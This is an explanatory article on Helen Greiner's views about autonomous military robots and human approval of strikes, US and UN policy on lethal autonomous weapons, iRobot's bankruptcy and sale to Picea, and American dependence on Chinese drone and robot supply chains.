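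Some weapons already search for targets. Defense One gave the example of Israel's Harpy, which identifies and attacks enemy radars. But a radar emits a signal that a machine can recognize, while a rifleman can look much like a farmer carrying a shovel. The meaning of "appropriately" is therefore crucial, and Greiner's slides don't define it.

### Robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested Greiner's prediction about jamming. Ukraine has ground robots that can hold and even retake territory, according to Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026). People fully control some of the machines, including those that carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. These are the dangerous jobs she had in mind for robots, and soldiers are doing them remotely with machines that have little autonomy.

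Aerial drones have moved further in the direction she predicted. A Ukrainian module called TFL-1 lets an attack drone continue on its own after a person has selected its target, which makes jamming less effective. The Fourth Law, which makes and sells the module, says it makes a drone four times more likely to hit. A person still chooses the target, as Greiner's reported position requires.

Full autonomy has been slower to arrive. CSIS found that most unmanned systems still need a continuous link to an operator and fail or drift off course without it. No one has fielded a system that can carry out a whole mission alone, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and Russia's V2U drone comes closest.

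The link also requires several people. A typical strike with one small attack drone takes three to six, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Davyd Aloian, a Ukrainian security official, told Defense One that one day "only like 10 guys" would approve the interception of incoming drones, and the rest of the process would be automatic. Quick approval may be acceptable there because shooting down a drone kills nobody aboard. If an army used the same arrangement against people, ten officers with a long queue of targets would have little time to think about each one. Greiner argued for sign-off because a robot could wait, but a large attack leaves much less time for waiting.

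### American policy and the Geneva decision

US policy is more permissive than Greiner's reported position. The main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon must be designed so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", in the words of the Department of Defense summary. This doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

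The 2012 directive set conditions for autonomous weapons, but Defense One's 2018 article mistakenly described it as a five-year ban. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, an official said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense, although some weapons need approval from senior officials. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 text listed degraded communications among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Greiner saw degraded communications mainly as a reason to build more autonomous machines.

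On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He noted that the existing rules limit where forces can use these weapons and require a way to stop them. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

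Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

CSIS wants the directive's definition to cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. Its argument also shows a gap in the test that Defense One attributed to Greiner, because a person can pull the trigger with little idea of why the software picked that target.

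International rules are at an earlier stage. On November 21, 2026, in Geneva, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

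The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Greiner's reported insistence that a human pull the trigger is close to that principle, but there is no sign that she has supported a treaty. Defense One noted that iRobot, Endeavor Robotics and CyPhy Works were not among the 116 robotics companies that signed a 2017 open letter asking the UN to ban killer robots. Greiner was still at CyPhy Works for most of that year, but as chief technology officer she did not set its policies.

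## Competition with China and the American robotics industry

In August 2019, while she was the Army acquisition office's robotics expert, Greiner gave a video interview at the Washington conference where she also spoke about sensors and common parts. The summary published with the video, Defense & Aerospace Report's *US Army's Greiner on Changing Role of Autonomy*, lists reducing reliance on China's technology and training young Americans in science and engineering among the topics, but does not include her comments on them.

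Greiner was much more specific in December 2025. On December 14, iRobot filed for bankruptcy and announced that Shenzhen Picea Robotics, the Chinese company that built most of its vacuum cleaners, would take it over. Greiner spoke as a co-founder, since she had stepped down as iRobot's chair 17 years earlier and left the Army job about five years before. Crowe (2025), in *Robotics industry reacts to iRobot's bankruptcy*, reprinted her short post on what went wrong, and she said more in a video interview soon after the filing.

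### Why iRobot failed

Greiner put "regulatory overreach" first. Amazon had agreed in 2022 to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion. The European Union and the US Federal Trade Commission, then led by Lina Khan, argued that Amazon could delist rival products or charge their makers more for advertising. The companies abandoned the deal in January 2024 (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘It’s a cage match’*). The deal would have kept iRobot in American hands, but the regulators did not start the company's decline, since its revenue had peaked at nearly $1.6 billion in 2021, before Amazon's offer.

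She also blamed tariffs on goods from China and later Vietnam, where contractors built the Roomba. Greiner wrote that avoiding tariffs by making complex, low-cost consumer goods in the United States was "impossible, sorry we would have loved to have done it". In the interview she said the country lacks cheap labor, workers skilled in intricate assembly and parts suppliers. She thought American factories could make more expensive robots. These probably include most military robots, since even the first PackBots cost $45,000 each.

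The third cause she gave was a cheap Chinese lidar sensor. iRobot had relied on cameras for navigation, and Greiner said she would probably have switched to lidar, because it works in the dark and copes better with unusual situations. She still expects cameras to win in the long run. In 2019 she advised the Army to favor passive sensors. That advice is compatible with using lidar in a vacuum cleaner, because laser pulses can reveal a robot's position, which matters in combat but not in a home.

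The last two causes were the company's own decisions. Greiner called taking on debt "crazy" because it delayed cost cuts while the problems grew. She dismissed share buybacks, in which a company spends cash on its own stock, as "financial games" that used up money for innovation. Bob Little, a robotics strategist at the technology company Novanta, made a similar argument in another post that Crowe collected. By his count, iRobot spent more than $400 million on buybacks over its lifetime, more than twice the $200 million bridge loan it later took from the investment firm Carlyle.

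Picea also took over iRobot through the company's debt. A Picea subsidiary acquired $191 million of that debt in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says* (2026). Lenders are repaid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, and Picea exchanged about $254 million in claims for all of the reorganized company's shares, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*.

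Colin Angle, who ran iRobot until early 2024, put more of the blame on China. He told the *Hard Fork* podcast that iRobot had briefly been the leading maker of robot vacuums in China, until the Chinese government decided to favor domestic companies. Those companies could then grow in a protected market before competing abroad. Angle agreed with Greiner about the Amazon deal ("we did it to ourselves") and admitted that iRobot had fallen behind on wet mopping. Rogelberg's account of the podcast includes no comment from him on buybacks or debt, and criticizing those would have meant criticizing his own management.

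Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, made the opposite case in his essay "How Wall Street ruined the Roomba and then blamed Lina Khan". Greiner's list allows for both explanations, which makes it more convincing than either alone. According to *Roomba bites the dust* (Liebergall, 2025), iRobot still had 42 percent of the US robot-vacuum market when it filed for bankruptcy, so a protected Chinese market can explain only part of its failure.

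### The sale and her proposal for a government purchase

Greiner wrote that Chinese ownership of iRobot was the worst outcome for the American lead in robots. "In a sane world, U.S. gov would buy the iRobot ...", she wrote, and would stretch the debt over a longer period. She added that iRobot had more than $500 million in sales, which fashionable robot start-ups would love to have.

The government would have had to pay Picea, iRobot's lender, or persuade it to wait. Buying the stock would have left Picea as the lender and rewarded shareholders who were about to get nothing, because the bankruptcy plan wiped out the common shares, as Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reported. Paying the $254 million in full would have cost less than a quarter of the budget for Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's competition for cheap attack drones. Public ownership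 also has some precedent, since the Trump administration has taken stakes in American mining companies, according to WRTV's *US seeks Chinese rare earth guarantees to fuel American drone dominance*.

If Greiner is right that nobody can make cheap consumer robots in the United States, a government-owned iRobot would still have needed Picea or a similar company to build the Roomba. Taxpayers would have bought the engineering team, the brand and the customer data, along with a business that was losing money.

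In the interview, Greiner found it "a little bit bizarre" that Amazon's bid had caused a huge outcry in the press while the Chinese takeover caused hardly any. But soon afterward, on January 8, 2026, Representatives Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, and Zach Nunn, a Republican, asked the Treasury secretary for a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Seek Scrutiny of China Ownership in iRobot Bankruptcy* (2026). CFIUS examines foreign takeovers for security risks and can refer them to the president, who may block them. On January 20 the government told the bankruptcy court that such a review could affect the sale's timing and terms, or prevent it. But the court confirmed the plan two days later, and Picea took full ownership on January 23. No CFIUS finding on the sale has become public.

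Greiner had said she wished the data would stay in the country. When the sale closed, iRobot (2026) announced a separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, with an independent board of US citizens, to protect US customers' data. This is the company's own description, and how well the arrangement works will depend on who can access the data. iRobot also said it would keep its headquarters and engineering in Bedford, Massachusetts. In September, iRobot (2026) unveiled the Roomba Duo, its first vacuum with two units, so product development has continued under the new owner.

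### From vacuum cleaners to military robots

The interviewer asked Greiner, as a former military adviser, whether such transfers of technology had implications for national security. She thought they did. She was worried about experience as well as data, because people who learn to build robots at one company go on to build other robots elsewhere, and a country needs that to happen at home.

iRobot's own history supports her, since it brought out the Roomba and sent PackBot to Afghanistan in the same year, 2002. Andrea Okerholm Huttlin, a former employee who now works on self-driving trucks, wrote that thousands of people had learned practical consumer robotics there. An engineer who has made a cheap robot find its way around a cluttered living room has skills that an Army supplier could use.

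Consumer products could also help by supporting parts suppliers and their factories. Picea says it has made more than 20 million robot vacuums, while the highest figure for PackBot is 6,000. A supplier with orders in the millions can make each motor or sensor much more cheaply and sell the same part to a military manufacturer. Its factories and trained workers would also be available if a war suddenly raised demand.

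Michael Robbins, who leads AUVSI, the trade association behind the 2019 conference, described another advantage when he testified to Congress in April 2026. He argued that robots improve through use, so a country that installs more of them also learns more. He said that China had installed 276,288 industrial robots in 2023, against 37,587 in the United States, and more than 80 percent of the humanoid robots installed worldwide in 2025 (Robbins, 2026, *Testimony of Michael Robbins*). AUVSI's members would benefit from public money and from restrictions on Chinese rivals. His figures cover robots in factories and elsewhere, so they are at best an indirect measure of military strength.

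Greiner thought Chinese humanoids were about as good as American ones, and cheaper because Chinese companies also focus on efficient manufacturing. She doubted that the current generation of humanoids would succeed as products, and wanted American companies to do something more inventive than focus on them.

Huang, Tsao and Snyder report in *US Security Concerns Grow Over Chinese Drones and Robotics* that a Chinese military promotional video showed a robot dog made by Unitree with an automatic rifle on its back, although Unitree says it does not work with the army. A promotional video is poor evidence of what a robot can do in combat, but this one does show that there may be little difference between a cheap commercial robot and an armed one.

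iRobot itself is a weak example of the danger. It had sold its defense business years before the bankruptcy, so Picea did not acquire PackBot. A reader's comment on The Robot Report says that the business went to private equity and then to FLIR, whose successor supplies the Army's Black Hornet drones. (Another roboticist, Anthony Nunez, thought iRobot had sold it too early.) The United States didn't lose a Roomba factory either. Greiner said the company had always manufactured the Roomba in China and more recently Vietnam, and she called the Chinese companies she had worked with "tremendous partners". Her remarks in 2025 were mostly about household products, and what changed hands was a brand, its data and the right to direct its engineers.

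Greiner said two other industries, solar panels and batteries, had also started in America and moved to China. Batteries are much more relevant to the Army's problem because small drones can't fly without them.

### Small drones

*U.S. Dependent on China for Key Drone Components*, published by Defense Mirror, cites research that puts China's share of the global drone market at around 90 percent. Huang and colleagues attribute "as much as 90%" of commercial drone sales to one Chinese company, DJI. The two figures can both be exact only if DJI has almost no Chinese competitors, but either one would mean that Chinese companies dominate the market. One American videographer told Huang and colleagues that her DJI drone cost thousands of dollars less than the alternatives and that she had not found another as responsive or safe.

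Drones are a stronger case than vacuums because armies use many of the same parts as hobbyists. RUSI (2025), a British defense think tank, found Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors throughout the small drones used in Ukraine. The motors need permanent magnets made from rare earth metals, and China's share of those magnets is 98 percent, according to an industry estimate in Gulf News' *300,000 drones ordered*. According to RUSI, this dependence gives Beijing leverage, and China tightened its export controls, particularly on Ukraine, while more drone parts reached Russia.

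American military drones depend on these parts too. Drones on Blue UAS, the Pentagon's list of trusted small drones, may not contain Chinese parts that can transmit data, but the ban doesn't cover motors, batteries or speed controllers. A DefenseScoop investigation found that most drones on the list still had Chinese-made parts, according to SOAA's *Pentagon’s “Trusted” Drone List Isn’t So American*. The rule reduces the risk of spying but does little about the risk that China will stop selling motors. The full extent of the dependence is also hard to know because the Pentagon can't see its supply chains below the top-tier contractors, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*.

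Most of the more than 3,000 public comments on the government's drone restrictions opposed them, and DJI says there is no evidence that its drones have ever sent data outside the United States. If DJI is right, the case for banning its drones as spying devices is much weaker. The supply problem remains, though, because the Army still needs companies willing to sell it motors.

Senator Wicker wrote in *Ending China's drone dominance with a made-in-America revival* that Congress had appropriated $2.5 billion for small drones, on which the military had rarely spent more than $100 million a year before. The money gives suppliers some of the certainty about future orders that Greiner asked for in 2019.

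New factories may not be ready in time. The Pentagon will be barred from buying battery materials from China from January 1, 2028, and manufacturers say they need 18 to 24 months to qualify a new component, according to an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2026). By December 2026, only 13 months remained. The US government has been asking China to keep supplying magnets, and has offered in return to extend waivers from the US ban on Chinese consumer drones, WRTV reported. In August 2026, China tightened restrictions on drone exports to the United States and sanctioned several American companies, according to Manufacturing Dive.

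### The 2026 restrictions on foreign robots

China was retaliating against a new American rule on robots. Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to be sold in the United States. On July 28, 2026, on the advice of national security agencies, the FCC (2026) stopped authorizing new models of foreign-made mobile robots unless the Department of War grants an exemption. Already approved models can stay on sale, and the rule doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. The agencies cited spying, remote hijacking and dependence on foreign supply chains, among other reasons. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* reports that they also wrote that robots were increasingly important to "US military dominance" and that the country therefore needed a domestic industrial base.

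This is close to Greiner's argument about keeping robotics in the country, but the rule is based on where a robot is built, while she was mainly worried about who owns the company. The rule also covers robot vacuums that meet its definition (K&L Gates, *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, 2026). Future Roombas are therefore at risk of being shut out of the American market (Mangalam, *The US foreign-made robot crackdown is coming for future Roombas too*, 2026). They would have faced the same risk if the government had bought iRobot but the factories had stayed in Asia.

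To get an exemption, a company has to present a plan for moving production to the United States, among other things. According to Schock (2026), *US-Saugroboter-Bann*, 13 robot makers had exemptions by the end of October, but the start-up Matic was the only vacuum maker among them. If Matic moves its production and can still sell at a price ordinary households will pay, Greiner was too pessimistic about American manufacturing.
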